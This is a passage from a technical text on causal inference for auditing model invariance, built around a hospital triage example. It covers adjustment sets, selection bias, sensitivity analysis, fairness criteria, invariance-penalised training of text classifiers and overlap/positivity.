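The model does worse at night for both critical and non-critical patients, but the night shift has more critical patients, and the two differences cancel. The hospital would conclude that the shift makes no difference, even though the model misses more than a quarter of critical patients at night and a tenth by day.

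Chernozhukov and colleagues open their textbook with real data that follow this pattern. They collected the prices and sales ranks of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon and fitted a line relating log price to a measure of log sales. The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from −0.008 to 0.050, so there was almost no association, even though economic theory predicts that raising the price of any one car would reduce its sales. The likely explanation is that a well-known brand or a television character raises both price and demand. Their equation for potential sales, Y(d) = αd + U, has the same form as the urgency score above.

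Researchers often rule out exact false passes by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Fawkes and colleagues mention results showing that for Gaussian and discrete models, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have probability zero under any continuous distribution. They also report the objection that some systems, such as policy decisions, balance effects on purpose. A hospital could do this by sending its most thorough writers to the shift with the sickest patients.

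Partial cancellation can also mislead. If the covariance between C and U were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the score would appear to fall by only 0.1 per unit of C, a fifth of the true effect.

### Selection into the file

Ignorability can fail even if a coin decides which shift sees each patient, because the file may not contain everyone. Suppose each shift receives 100 mild cases, 50 of them in pain, and the model marks only the patients in pain as urgent on either shift. During the day, everyone stays to see a doctor. At night the wait is longer, and 25 of the patients without pain go home before anyone writes a note. The file then shows urgent marks for 50 of 100 patients by day (50%) and 50 of 75 by night (67%). The rates differ because the shift affects which patients are in the file, even though it does not affect how the model marks any of them.

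Shift and pain both affect inclusion in the file, so an auditor who uses the file conditions on a common effect of the two, which opens a path between them. Adjusting for pain would block that path. If inclusion depends on the note itself, for example because the hospital archives only long notes, no adjustment set meets the graphical criterion, because inclusion is then downstream of a variable on the causal path.

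Fawkes and colleagues raise this problem for fairness research. In their main example, a law school wants to predict applicants' first-year grades without discriminating by sex, and it has the college grades and admission test scores of people who attended law school. In the general population, sex at birth is close to random, so ignorability is plausible. Law school applicants are not a random sample, because whether someone applies depends on their grades and may depend on their sex. Ignorability among applicants would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the test, with the same distribution of results as the women who applied. This is implausible if society discourages women from careers in law.

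Fawkes and colleagues show that ignorability still holds after selection if and only if changing a person's sex would multiply their chance of being in the dataset by the same factor for everyone, the ratio of the two groups' overall selection rates. This condition can sometimes be refuted. The Adult dataset, often used in fairness research, consists of census records that meet fixed rules, such as positive working hours and yearly earnings above $100. Overall, women are about 0.48 times as likely as men to be in it. But a woman in the census who meets the rules is certain to be included, so if the condition held, her chance of inclusion as a man would have to be 1/0.48, or more than 200%.

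The affected methods fit a causal model with independent noise to the selected data, then build a predictor that is fair according to that model. Fawkes and colleagues prove that such a predictor satisfies demographic parity on the selected data. They argue that when ignorability fails, the predictor achieves only demographic parity, because the model's counterfactuals no longer describe what would have happened to anyone. For example, suppose a disability halves the time a student can study. An applicant who did well enough to apply despite the disability would probably have been exceptional without it, but the fitted model compares this person with an average applicant without a disability.

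When the attribute affects the other features, a researcher defending ignorability has to argue that the dataset covers the whole population, that selection does not depend on those features (as in a random sample), or that the selection effects balance exactly. Fawkes and colleagues think the last argument is unlikely to succeed. They leave race out of their formal analysis because they do not find ignorability plausible for race even in the general population.

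### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An auditor who cannot rule out a hidden cause can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a version that requires only a confidence interval. Suppose the model fails the test because the share of severe patients it marks urgent is 10 percentage points higher at night than by day, with a 95% interval from 6 to 14. To overturn this result, hidden causes would have to make the night patients at least 6 points more likely than the day patients to be marked urgent even if the day shift had seen both groups.

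The approach goes back to the debate over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that, to explain the link, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which they considered implausible. Geneticists have since found variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer, but Zhang and Small report that the strongest comparison gives an odds ratio for cancer of only 1.7.

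A large threshold does not always mean a robust result. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The vitamin group lived about 160 days longer on average, with a 95% interval from 100 to 220 days. Randomised trials later found no benefit, although it might have seemed unlikely that hidden causes could account for even 100 days of survival. The comparison had left out disease stage, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin patients terminal much earlier. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) says that sensitivity analysis "cannot substitute for thoughtful covariate selection". A triage audit that had not recorded severity would have the same weakness as the vitamin study.

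An analyst can judge a threshold by comparing it with the influence of a recorded variable. If severity shifts the urgent rate by 50 points, a hidden cause that shifts it by 6 is easy to imagine, but such a cause would have to be unusual if everything recorded shifts the rate by less than 2. This comparison is only a guide because a hidden confounder could be stronger than any measured one, as *confoundvis* (2026) points out. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) objects that thresholds do not show how plausible such a confounder is, and proposes putting a probability distribution on its strength. The result is a probability that depends on the distribution the analyst chose.

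If the predictor passes the test, the concern is instead that a hidden cause conceals an effect. The auditor first decides how large an effect would matter, say 10 percentage points. If the observed gap is zero with an interval from −3 to 3, hidden causes would have to push the rates at least 7 points in the opposite direction to conceal an effect that large. In the example with critical patients, the hidden difference is 16 points, because the day shift would have marked 82% of the night shift's severe patients urgent, compared with 66% of its own. The hospital has to decide whether its two shifts could differ by that much.

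Shen, Visoki and colleagues (2024), in *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions*, develop this for weighted estimates. Their parameter Λ is the largest factor by which hidden causes can make a case's correct weight differ from its estimated weight. The analyst raises Λ until the range of possible effects includes the size that matters. In their data on American adolescents, suicidal thoughts were 25 percentage points more common among sexual minority youth than among heterosexual youth. They estimated that equalising parental support would remove 4 of those points. The range includes zero once Λ reaches 1.09, but it doesn't include the whole 25-point gap until Λ reaches 1.68. The data therefore gave much stronger evidence against a very large effect than for a small one.

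### Several candidate sets

Sometimes the auditor has a short list of sets and does not know which is valid. In the advice line example, one auditor might adjust for severity alone and another for both severity and calls. If at least one set on the list is valid, an invariant model must pass under that set, so a model that fails under every set is not invariant. A model that passes under every set has passed under a valid one. It is harder to know what to conclude when a model passes under some sets and fails under others.

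Adjusting for every variable in the candidate sets can bias the estimate, and so can adjusting only for the variables the sets share. *Which Covariates to Adjust for?* (Ghosh and Rothenhäusler, 2026) shows this with two simulations, each comparing a set of one covariate with a set that adds a second. The second covariate is a common cause in one simulation, so it should be included, but it produces M-bias in the other, so it should be left out. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95% intervals from the wrong set never contained the true effect. An interval wide enough to cover the results from both sets did contain it, but such an interval stays wide however much data the analyst collects.

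Their solution is to reweight the cases, using only covariates that all the sets share, until every set gives the same average effect. Since one of the sets is valid, this is the true average effect in the reweighted population. In the simulations, the resulting intervals were less than half as wide as the combined ones and contained this effect about 95% of the time. However, the effect in the reweighted population can differ from the effect in the original one. In the simulation with two common causes, the true effect was 1 in the original population and about 2.1 in the reweighted one.

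In an invariance audit, this change of population matters less when the result refutes invariance. If no patient's mark depends on the shift, the average effect is zero in every population, so a clearly non-zero effect in the reweighted population refutes almost-sure invariance. A zero effect is much weaker evidence for invariance, because the original population may have a different average and effects at different severities can cancel. The method can also have no solution. For example, if adjusting for one set gives a higher urgent rate at night at every severity, and adjusting for the other gives no gap at any severity, no reweighting by severity will make the two estimates agree.

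Yang, Lee and Westling (2023), in *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests*, keep the original population and test only whether the average effect is zero. They multiply the estimates from all the candidate sets. If the true effect is zero and one set is valid, that set's estimate should be close to zero, and so should the product. A product clearly different from zero therefore counts against invariance, even if the same hidden cause biases several of the other estimates. But an invalid set can also give an estimate of zero by coincidence, as in the false pass above, and hide a real effect that the valid set's estimate would have shown. The test also rejects less often than its nominal error rate allows when two or more of the quantities being estimated are zero, as happens when the model is invariant and several sets are valid.

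Other methods try to learn from the data which set is valid. Under extra assumptions, a valid set can imply independences that an analyst can check. *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling, 2026) gives more weight to the sets whose implied independences hold. In one of the paper's calculations, with one correct model and two incorrect ones, this reduces the worst possible bias by a factor of roughly 30. The guarantee requires at least one candidate that is both correct and testable. The checks also typically assume faithfulness, so exact cancellation can make them fail too.

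De Bartolomeis and colleagues use data from several environments, such as hospitals, and search for a set of covariates given which the treatment or the outcome behaves the same way in all of them. Their method needs no causal graph, but it assumes that the data contain no variable on the causal path. In an audit, the note is such a variable. If the auditor left it in, the search could select the note, because a fixed model gives the same mark to the same note in every hospital. The auditor would then be running the test that no model can fail. The auditor therefore has to remove the note and everything computed from it before the search. The search can then succeed only if the file contains all the direct causes of the shift, the shift depends on them in the same way at every hospital, and the hospitals differ enough in other respects for the search to reject the wrong sets.

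None of these methods helps if every candidate set is invalid. If the hospital never recorded which patients were critical, every set lacks that variable, and they may all give the same wrong answer. Sensitivity analysis still applies, because it does not assume that any set is valid.

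## How the label's causal role changes the test

Whether an auditor should adjust for the true label Y depends on whether Y causes the input or the input causes Y. Adjusting can be necessary in one case and can invalidate the test in the other. Veitch and colleagues derived the right test for each case, then trained text classifiers to pass it to see whether this made them more invariant.

In the triage hospital, the label could be either a cause or an effect of the input, the doctor's note. Suppose that a specialist examines each patient the next day and records whether the patient had needed urgent care. This label causes the input, because the doctor wrote the note to describe the condition the patient already had. If a nurse instead reads only the note a week later and records whether it describes an urgent case, the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues find both kinds of label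 in online reviews. A film's star rating causes the text of the review, because the author writes to explain a judgement already formed. The text of a product review causes its "helpful" votes.

### Splitting the input

In both of their graphs, the context affects part of the input and also has a non-causal association with the label. The association can come from confounding, when something unrecorded affects both C and Y, or from selection, when C and Y both affect which cases enter the file. Veitch and colleagues divide the input by its causal relations to C and Y:

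- The unaffected part is whatever the context does not change, such as the symptoms that a doctor would report on either shift.
- The context-only part depends on the context but has no causal link to the label. The heading of the night template is an example.
- The shared part has causal links to both. If night notes are shorter, and the nurse takes short notes less seriously, then length belongs here.

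A "part" of the note is any information someone could compute from it, not necessarily a stretch of text. In the earlier example, the night template adds two words, so the word count depends on the shift, but whether the count is odd or even belongs to the unaffected part.

Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor is almost surely invariant exactly when it uses only the part of the input that the context does not affect, and that such a part exists if the context takes discrete values. The auditor does not have to identify this part, but it may contain nothing useful. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all discrete causal models, an invariant function can use only variables that are not downstream of the context. If the context affects every variable the predictor uses, the only invariant predictors are almost always those that give every patient the same prediction.

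Requiring invariance can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the words "night surgeon called" appear in a note exactly when the patient came at night and needed urgent care. A model that marks these notes urgent is always right about them, but an invariant model cannot use the words, because the same patient's day note would not contain them. Veitch and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that the best invariant predictor is not always the best predictor, even when predictors are judged by their worst performance across possible changes in the association between context and label.

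### When the label causes the input

An invariant predictor must pass the test under every valid adjustment set, so the auditor needs to know whether the label Y is a valid adjustment set. This argument, from Fawkes and Evans, does not require the context variable to be discrete, unlike the proof by Veitch and colleagues.

With the specialist's label, the non-causal path is C ← U → Y → X → Ŷ under confounding, where U is the unrecorded common cause. Under selection, it is C → file ← Y → X → Ŷ, and the path is open because the auditor sees only cases in the file. Both paths pass through Y, and in neither do the arrows meet head to head there, so adjusting for Y blocks them. Nothing on the causal path C → X → Ŷ affects Y, so the graphical criterion allows it. The label is therefore a valid adjustment set, and the test is

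Ŷ ⊥ C | Y.

Among patients who needed urgent care, the model should mark the same share urgent on both shifts, and likewise among patients who did not. The empty set is invalid because it leaves the non-causal path open.

### When the input causes the label

With the nurse's label and confounding, the path is C ← U → Y ← X → Ŷ. The arrows now meet head to head at Y, so the path is blocked unless the auditor adjusts for the label. The empty set is valid, and the test is simply

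Ŷ ⊥ C.

The graphical criterion rules out adjusting for Y because Y is downstream of the note. For example, suppose the hospital has two sites with 200 notes each. Staff write 150 of the notes at night at the first site and 50 at the second. Half the notes from each shift at each site mention chest pain, and the model marks exactly those urgent. The nurse at the first site labels every note urgent, while the nurse at the second labels only the notes that mention chest pain urgent.

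The model is invariant, and it marks 50% of notes urgent on both shifts. But among notes the nurses labelled urgent, it marks 100 of 175 night notes (57%) and 100 of 125 day notes (80%). A test that adjusted for the label would reject the model. The label has the same role here as calls to the telephone advice line had earlier.

Selection is harder to handle. Suppose one nurse labels 200 notes from each shift. Half of each shift's notes mention chest pain, and the model again marks exactly those urgent. On both shifts, the nurse labels 80% of the chest-pain notes urgent and 20% of the others. The hospital archives every day note, but it keeps only the night notes that the nurse labelled urgent and a quarter of the other night notes.

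| Archived notes | Day notes | Marked urgent | Night notes | Marked urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's label: urgent | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Nurse's label: not urgent | 100 | 20 (20%) | 25 | 5 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 100 (50%) | 125 | 85 (68%) |

The raw rates differ only because the archive's rule opens the path C → archive ← Y ← X → Ŷ. Adjusting for Y blocks this path, so the test is again Ŷ ⊥ C | Y.

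Adjusting for the label works only if the shift does not influence the nurse through the note. Suppose that terse night notes alarm the nurse, who labels 90% of night notes with chest pain urgent and 60% of the others. Among notes labelled urgent, the model marks 80% by day but only 60% at night (90 of 150), even though it is still invariant. The label is now a common effect of chest pain and the night wording, so adjusting for it opens a path between them. The auditor cannot leave the label out either, because that reopens the path through the archive.

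Veitch and colleagues therefore require the association between context and label to be "purely spurious", meaning that the label is independent of the whole input given the context and the unaffected part. They also require no confounding, because confounding would bias the adjusted comparison in the same way as in the two-site example. The label is then downstream only of the unaffected part, which the shift does not change, so the graphical criterion allows the label once the graph shows the parts of the note separately.

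Taken literally, their independence condition is slightly too weak. Suppose every note has a heading that names the shift, and the nurse labels a note urgent if it has either a night heading or chest pain but not both. The shift and chest pain determine the label, so the rest of the note adds no information about it and the condition holds. Yet among notes labelled urgent, the model marks every day note and no night note. The condition has to rule out any influence of the shift on the label through the note, but independence cannot guarantee this when part of the note copies the shift.

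### Demographic parity and equalized odds

If the context is a protected attribute such as sex, both tests check fairness criteria. The condition Ŷ ⊥ C is demographic parity, and Ŷ ⊥ C | Y is equalized odds, which requires the groups to have the same rate of positive predictions among actual positives and the same rate among actual negatives.

| Causal direction | Source of the association between C and Y | Test | Fairness criterion |
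|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding or selection | Ŷ ⊥ C given Y | Equalized odds |
| Input causes label | Confounding | Ŷ ⊥ C | Demographic parity |
| Input causes label | Selection, if purely spurious | Ŷ ⊥ C given Y | Equalized odds |

The two criteria generally conflict. Veitch and colleagues suggest choosing between them by taking counterfactual fairness as the basic requirement and testing whichever criterion it implies for the data at hand. They leave open whether this is ethically sound. Researchers also disagree about whether a criterion can, conversely, imply counterfactual fairness.

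The wrong test can reject an invariant model or pass one that responds to the context. The earlier model whose raw rates differed only because the night shift saw more severe patients illustrates the first error. With the specialist's label in place of severity, that model passes the correct test but fails demographic parity. For the second error, suppose that 20% of day patients and 60% of night patients needed urgent care. A model marks 80% of patients in need and 30% of the others by day, but only 60% and 10% at night. Its raw rate is 40% on both shifts, so it satisfies demographic parity even though it misses 40% of patients in need at night, compared with 20% by day.

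Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add a third criterion, calibration. It requires Y ⊥ C | Ŷ, meaning that among cases with the same prediction, the same share are truly positive in every group. They match each criterion to one way in which data can become biased:

- Under measurement error, the group affects the recorded label but not the true one. For example, race may affect whether the police report a crime but not whether someone commits it. The matching criterion is demographic parity.
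- Under selection on the label, the group and the label both affect who is in the data, and the match is equalized odds.
- Under selection on the predictors, the group and the input both affect who is in the data. This can happen when a bank has records only of people who chose to become its customers. The match is calibration.

To check this, they took the Adult income data and assigned people at random to two artificial groups. In one group they changed the recorded race to "Other" for most people, so that the group affected the input. They then created each kind of bias in turn and trained a model on the input and the group. To get a counterfactually fair predictor, they averaged the model's predictions with the group set to each value. These were the differences between the groups:

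| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, the fair predictor's violation is close to zero only on the matching criterion. An auditor who did not know how the data were generated could use the wrong criterion and find large violations by a predictor that ignores the group.

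Unlike the other two criteria, calibration follows from invariance only if the prediction keeps all the information about the label contained in the part of the input that the context variable does not affect. Suppose group membership does not affect income, so a bank's model that approves everyone above a certain income is invariant to group membership. If the bank attracts richer customers from one group, approved customers from that group may repay more often, in which case the model fails calibration.

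### Why passing is not sufficient

Passing the right test does not prove almost-sure invariance. One of the two reasons Veitch and colleagues give is that the test concerns distributions, while almost-sure invariance concerns individual cases, a difference the exclusive-or model illustrates. They note that a model that is only interventionally invariant could satisfy the same independence. Marginal interventional invariance is enough for Ŷ ⊥ C, but the test given Y needs invariance at each value of the label.

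The other reason is that the context can affect predictions even when the two are independent in the data. This can happen if some contexts never occur in the file. A model's predictions might be the same for day and night notes but change for notes that use the public holiday template, which the hospital introduced after compiling the file. It can also happen if the graph omits a common cause of context and input, as when the unrecorded critical patients hid the model's worse performance at night.

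Veitch and colleagues also assume in their graphs that the unaffected part of the input is associated with the context only through the label. The original triage example violates this assumption, because severe patients tend to come at night and doctors on both shifts describe their symptoms. With the nurse's label, a model that relies on those symptoms would fail the test Ŷ ⊥ C even if it were invariant. Veitch and colleagues say that their procedure is too conservative in such cases and discards useful information.

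Training a model to pass the test could cause it to lose information or, worse, to respond to the context. A model can equalise its rates by using the context to offset the difference between patients, as the earlier urgency score, −0.5C + U, does.

If the file records severity, the auditor can avoid the problem by adjusting for it. With the nurse's label, the auditor adjusts for severity alone instead of adjusting for nothing. With the specialist's label, the auditor can adjust for both severity and the label, or for severity alone if the label is associated with the shift only through severity.

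### Training models to pass the test

Veitch and colleagues tested whether enforcing the independence makes a model more invariant. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, with a penalty added to the usual training objective. The penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between the two contexts. A marginal penalty compares all cases and so enforces Ŷ ⊥ C, while a conditional penalty compares cases with the same label and enforces Ŷ ⊥ C | Y.

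The first experiment used an artificial context, so the exact counterfactual text was available. The researchers took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first twenty tokens of each, and assigned each review to one of two contexts by coin flip. They added "xxxxx" to every "the" and "and" in one context, and "yyyyy" in the other. The label was whether the review gave four or five stars. They then resampled the reviews so that label and context, both coded 0 or 1, agreed 30% of the time, which left 13,315 reviews for training.

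The label causes the text here, so the conditional penalty matches the causal structure. Swapping the suffixes flipped the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty and in 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also made the model more stable, but much less accurate.

For a more natural test, they used the star rating as the context, as a stand-in for the reviewer's sentiment. They built one dataset for each causal direction:

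- To predict whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label, they used 58,393 training reviews. They created the association by requiring a different number of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful.
- To predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, where the label causes the text, they used 157,616 training reviews. They created the association by choosing which reviews to include.

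They replaced positive adjectives in the reviews with random negative ones and vice versa. In both datasets, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these changes. On the clothing data, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive. They do not explain this, but a likely reason is that when label and sentiment are associated, an accurate model can equalise its raw rates only by responding to sentiment.

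The models with the matching penalty were also much more accurate than the model without a penalty when the association between label and sentiment changed. In training, the two agreed 30% of the time. When they agreed 80% of the time, the model without a penalty did worse than chance at predicting helpfulness. But the models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

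The last experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions, so the context was the presence of a negation word. Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst-performing combination of label and context and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not help. When the penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair.

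Together, the experiments suggest that independence is a useful proxy for invariance in models trained in the ordinary way, provided the test matches the causal direction. The suffix experiment is the strongest evidence because it measured flips on exact counterfactuals. Swapping adjectives only approximates what a reviewer with the opposite opinion would have written, and the MNLI experiment measured accuracy rather than invariance. An auditor who receives a finished model can be less sure, because a model could pass the test without being invariant.

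### Conditioning on the label in later work

Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, use the label-conditional test whenever the label causes the input. They prove that if predictions are independent of all the bias variables given the label, the model has a property they call causal stability. For example, Waterbirds, one of their datasets, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the bird. For a causally stable model, changing the kind of bird would have the same effect on the distribution of predictions whether or not the background changed with it.

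They present this as closing the gap that Veitch and colleagues left, since the independence is now sufficient as well as observable. But it is sufficient for a weaker property, causal stability. That property compares distributions, so the exclusive-or model satisfies it too.

Their framework also covers contexts that cause the label, which the graphs of Veitch and colleagues exclude. For example, age affects both how a brain scan looks and whether someone has Alzheimer's disease. The disease lies on a causal path from age to the prediction, so adjusting for it does not give the total effect of age. A model can pass the test given the diagnosis even though making the patients older would change its predictions, because more of them would have the disease. The test checks invariance with the label held fixed, which is usually what a doctor wants. The same distinction would matter in the triage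 example if long waits at night made patients sicker.

Kavak and colleagues enforce the independence by penalising conditional distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are conditionally independent. On MNLI with a small version of BERT, accuracy in the worst group was 61.6% without any correction, 62.7% with a conditional penalty like that of Veitch and colleagues, and 76.0% with the new penalty. How well a method enforces the independence can therefore matter a great deal. However, a method that trains directly for the worst group, without enforcing the independence, reached 75.5%, so high accuracy in the worst group is not evidence of independence, let alone invariance.

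A more direct check used computer-generated images of simple shapes, for which the researchers could produce true counterfactuals. The model had to tell large shapes from small ones, and the shape's horizontal and vertical positions were the biases. An ordinary network changed its predictions substantially when the researchers moved a shape. Penalising dependence on both positions almost eliminated these changes. When the penalty covered only the horizontal position, the model became less sensitive to both positions, but some sensitivity remained.

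## Positivity: comparing contexts only where both occur

In almost every example so far, both shifts saw patients of every severity, as positivity requires. Without that overlap, a model can pass the test because there was nothing to compare. Conditional independence, in its general form, requires that for every mark y, shift c and severity s that occurs,

P(Ŷ = y, C = c | S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | S = s) P(C = c | S = s).

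Suppose severe patients come only at night, so that P(C = night | S = high) = 1. Both sides of the equation then equal the share of severe patients with mark y when c = night, and zero when c = day. The equation therefore holds for severe patients whatever the model does with their notes.

In the extreme case, S determines C exactly and every predictor passes. For example, an auditor might adjust for the hour of arrival, because people who arrive at different hours have different complaints. But each hour belongs to one shift, so no hour contains notes from both, and even the earlier model that marks every night note urgent and no day note urgent would pass. An admissions audit can't compare men and women in a department where all the applicants are of one sex, and a test of whether a system behaves differently when tested can't make that comparison on inputs that occur only in tests.

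### Severe patients who come only at night

Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 patients:

| Severity | Day notes | Urgent by day | Night notes | Urgent by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 60 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| High | 0 | unknown | 400 | 280 (70%) |

The model passes, because the rates among mild patients are equal and severe patients offer no comparison. Mild cases are 60% of the total and severe cases 40%, so the adjusted night rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%. The adjusted day rate is

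0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × q,

where q is the share of severe patients the model would mark urgent by day. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the adjusted day rate lies between 12% and 52%. A model that ignores the shift would have q = 70%. A model that cannot read the part of the day template where doctors record vital signs might have q = 0. Both could have produced this file.

The gap matters less if the hospital asks only about the patients its day shift sees. They are all mild, and the data on mild night patients show that the model would have marked 20% of the day patients urgent at night too. For the night shift's patients, the file shows only that the model would have marked between 9% and 66% of them urgent during the day.

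A failed test is still informative. If the model had marked 30% of mild patients urgent at night and 20% by day, and ignorability held among those patients, the gap would refute almost-sure invariance, whatever the model did with severe patients.

Whether more data would help depends on why the combination is missing. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, distinguish structural violations, where a group has no chance of receiving one of the treatments, from practical ones, where the chance is small. If three severe patients came by day last year, another year of records will add a few more, but it will add none if ambulances take every severe daytime patient to a trauma centre. In some structural cases the question has no answer. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, for whom the effect of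 a hysterectomy is undefined. The triage question is still meaningful, because the hospital could start accepting severe patients by day and would then want to know how the model treats their notes.

### More variables, less overlap

An auditor worried about hidden causes will want to add variables to S. Each addition makes ignorability more plausible, except when it introduces M-bias, but also makes the shift easier to predict from S. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how severe this conflict becomes when S contains many variables.

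They study strict overlap, which requires a constant η > 0 such that, for every patient,

η ≤ P(C = night | S) ≤ 1 − η.

This is stronger than positivity, which allows probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Many estimators need the stronger condition because they divide by these probabilities. Let S consist of p numerical variables, and let μ_day,k and μ_night,k be the averages of the k-th variable on each shift. If half the patients come on each shift, strict overlap implies

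(1/p) Σ_k |μ_day,k − μ_night,k| ≤ √[ (λ/p) × (1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) ].

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix, computed on whichever shift gives the smaller value. It measures how strongly the variables move together, and it equals 1 if they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In that case, with η = 0.1, the average difference between the shifts is at most 0.84 standard deviations for 10 variables, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. With a text embedding of 1,000 such numbers, patients on the two shifts would need to be nearly identical on average.

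The bound shrinks because small differences add up across variables. Suppose the variables are independent and normally distributed, and each has a mean 0.2 standard deviations higher on the night shift. The best classifier then identifies the shift correctly 54% of the time from one variable, 84% from 100 and 99.9% from 1,000. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can be right more than a share 1 − η of the time, so with 1,000 such variables η can be at most 0.001.

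The bound need not shrink if, for example, 1,000 laboratory values all reflect the same underlying illness, because λ then grows with p. Overlap can also hold if the shift depends on only a few of the variables, because overlap in those few guarantees overlap in the whole set. But D'Amour and colleagues point out that those few variables must then be enough for ignorability on their own, which may not be plausible.

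The conflict is especially severe with text. The doctor's note cannot go into S, but a referral letter written beforehand could. The letter may describe symptoms that the severity grade misses, but it may also reveal when the patient left for the hospital, and therefore the shift.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, examine the extreme case, where the cause of interest is itself a property of the text. Their example is whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The full text determines whether an email is polite, so adjusting for all of it to account for topic and style violates positivity. They therefore train a language model to predict the outcome for each text as if it were polite and as if it were rude, and adjust only for those two predictions. This keeps the information that matters for the outcome and discards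 wording that reveals only politeness. The method works if the information it keeps does not itself determine politeness.

Zhang and Cai looked for the same problem in hospital data in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025). They estimated the probability that each intensive care patient with sepsis received intravenous fluids. With 42 structured variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, 8% of patients had an estimated probability below 0.03 or above 0.97. When they added physicians' notes, the share rose to 20%. The notes may not explain the whole increase, because Zhang and Cai also switched from logistic regression to a neural network when they added them.

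The share fell to zero when their method selected only some of the words, including "sepsis" and "hypotension". This does not establish that the selected words are enough for ignorability. Their method checks whether the unexplained parts of treatment and outcome are still dependent. Under their assumptions, dependence shows that the selection has left out a common cause, but they acknowledge that independence does not show that it has kept them all.

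Some variables reduce overlap without making ignorability more plausible. For example, a daytime job may affect when patients come but not what their notes contain. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* recommends modelling the probability of exposure with only the variables needed to control bias. In its simulations, adjusting for a variable that affected only the exposure made estimates less precise, and also more biased if some confounding remained. An auditor should therefore leave the job out of S, unless it also affects the note or blocks a path that no other variable in S blocks.

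### Finding the region of overlap

Researchers often don't check whether positivity holds. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported checking for violations.

The auditor first estimates P(C | S). With two severities, the auditor can count the notes in each cell. With many variables, the auditor trains a classifier to predict the shift from S and checks its most extreme probabilities. Extreme weights also reveal the problem. A severe day patient who had a 1% chance of coming by day gets a weight of 100, so one unusual note can move the whole estimate. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* recommends looking for extreme weights early in the analysis. It also warns that capping them stabilizes estimates but can introduce substantial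 bias if the cap is too low.

A plot of estimated probabilities can be misleading because the most extreme estimate can be far from the true extreme, even with a large sample and a correctly specified model. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues show this in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies* (2021) and propose an "O-value", an upper confidence limit for the largest η that satisfies strict overlap. One version uses the limit that strict overlap places on classifier accuracy. The auditor trains a classifier on half the file and tests it on the other half. If its accuracy is at least 96% with 95% confidence, then η is at most 0.04 with the same confidence.

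A small O-value is strong evidence of poor overlap, but a large one does not establish good overlap, because overlap may be poor in a rare group with very few records in the file. An auditor who finds a large O-value can therefore write "we found no evidence of poor overlap", but not "the shifts overlap for all patients".

### Restricting the claim

If overlap is poor for some patients, the auditor can trim them from the comparison. In the example with no severe day patients, only mild patients remain. The conclusion then changes from "the model's marks do not depend on the shift" to "among mild patients, the model marks the same share urgent on both shifts". If ignorability holds, the second statement supports conditional invariance for mild patients only.

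With many variables, the auditor might keep only patients whose probability of coming at night is between 0.1 and 0.9, but this may leave very few. Among the patients kept, even the best possible classifier gets the shift wrong at least 10% of the time. If its error rate over all patients is 3%, the patients kept can make up at most 3%/10% = 30% of the total. D'Amour and colleagues prove a corresponding limit for any threshold. If adding variables eventually makes the shift perfectly predictable, this trimming removes almost everyone.

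Readers also need to know whom the result covers. A hospital manager can understand "mild patients" but will get little from "patients with an estimated probability between 0.1 and 0.9". *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* argues that descriptions of the overlap region must make sense to people who are not machine learning experts. Such a description can also show where more data is needed, which here is on severe patients during the day.

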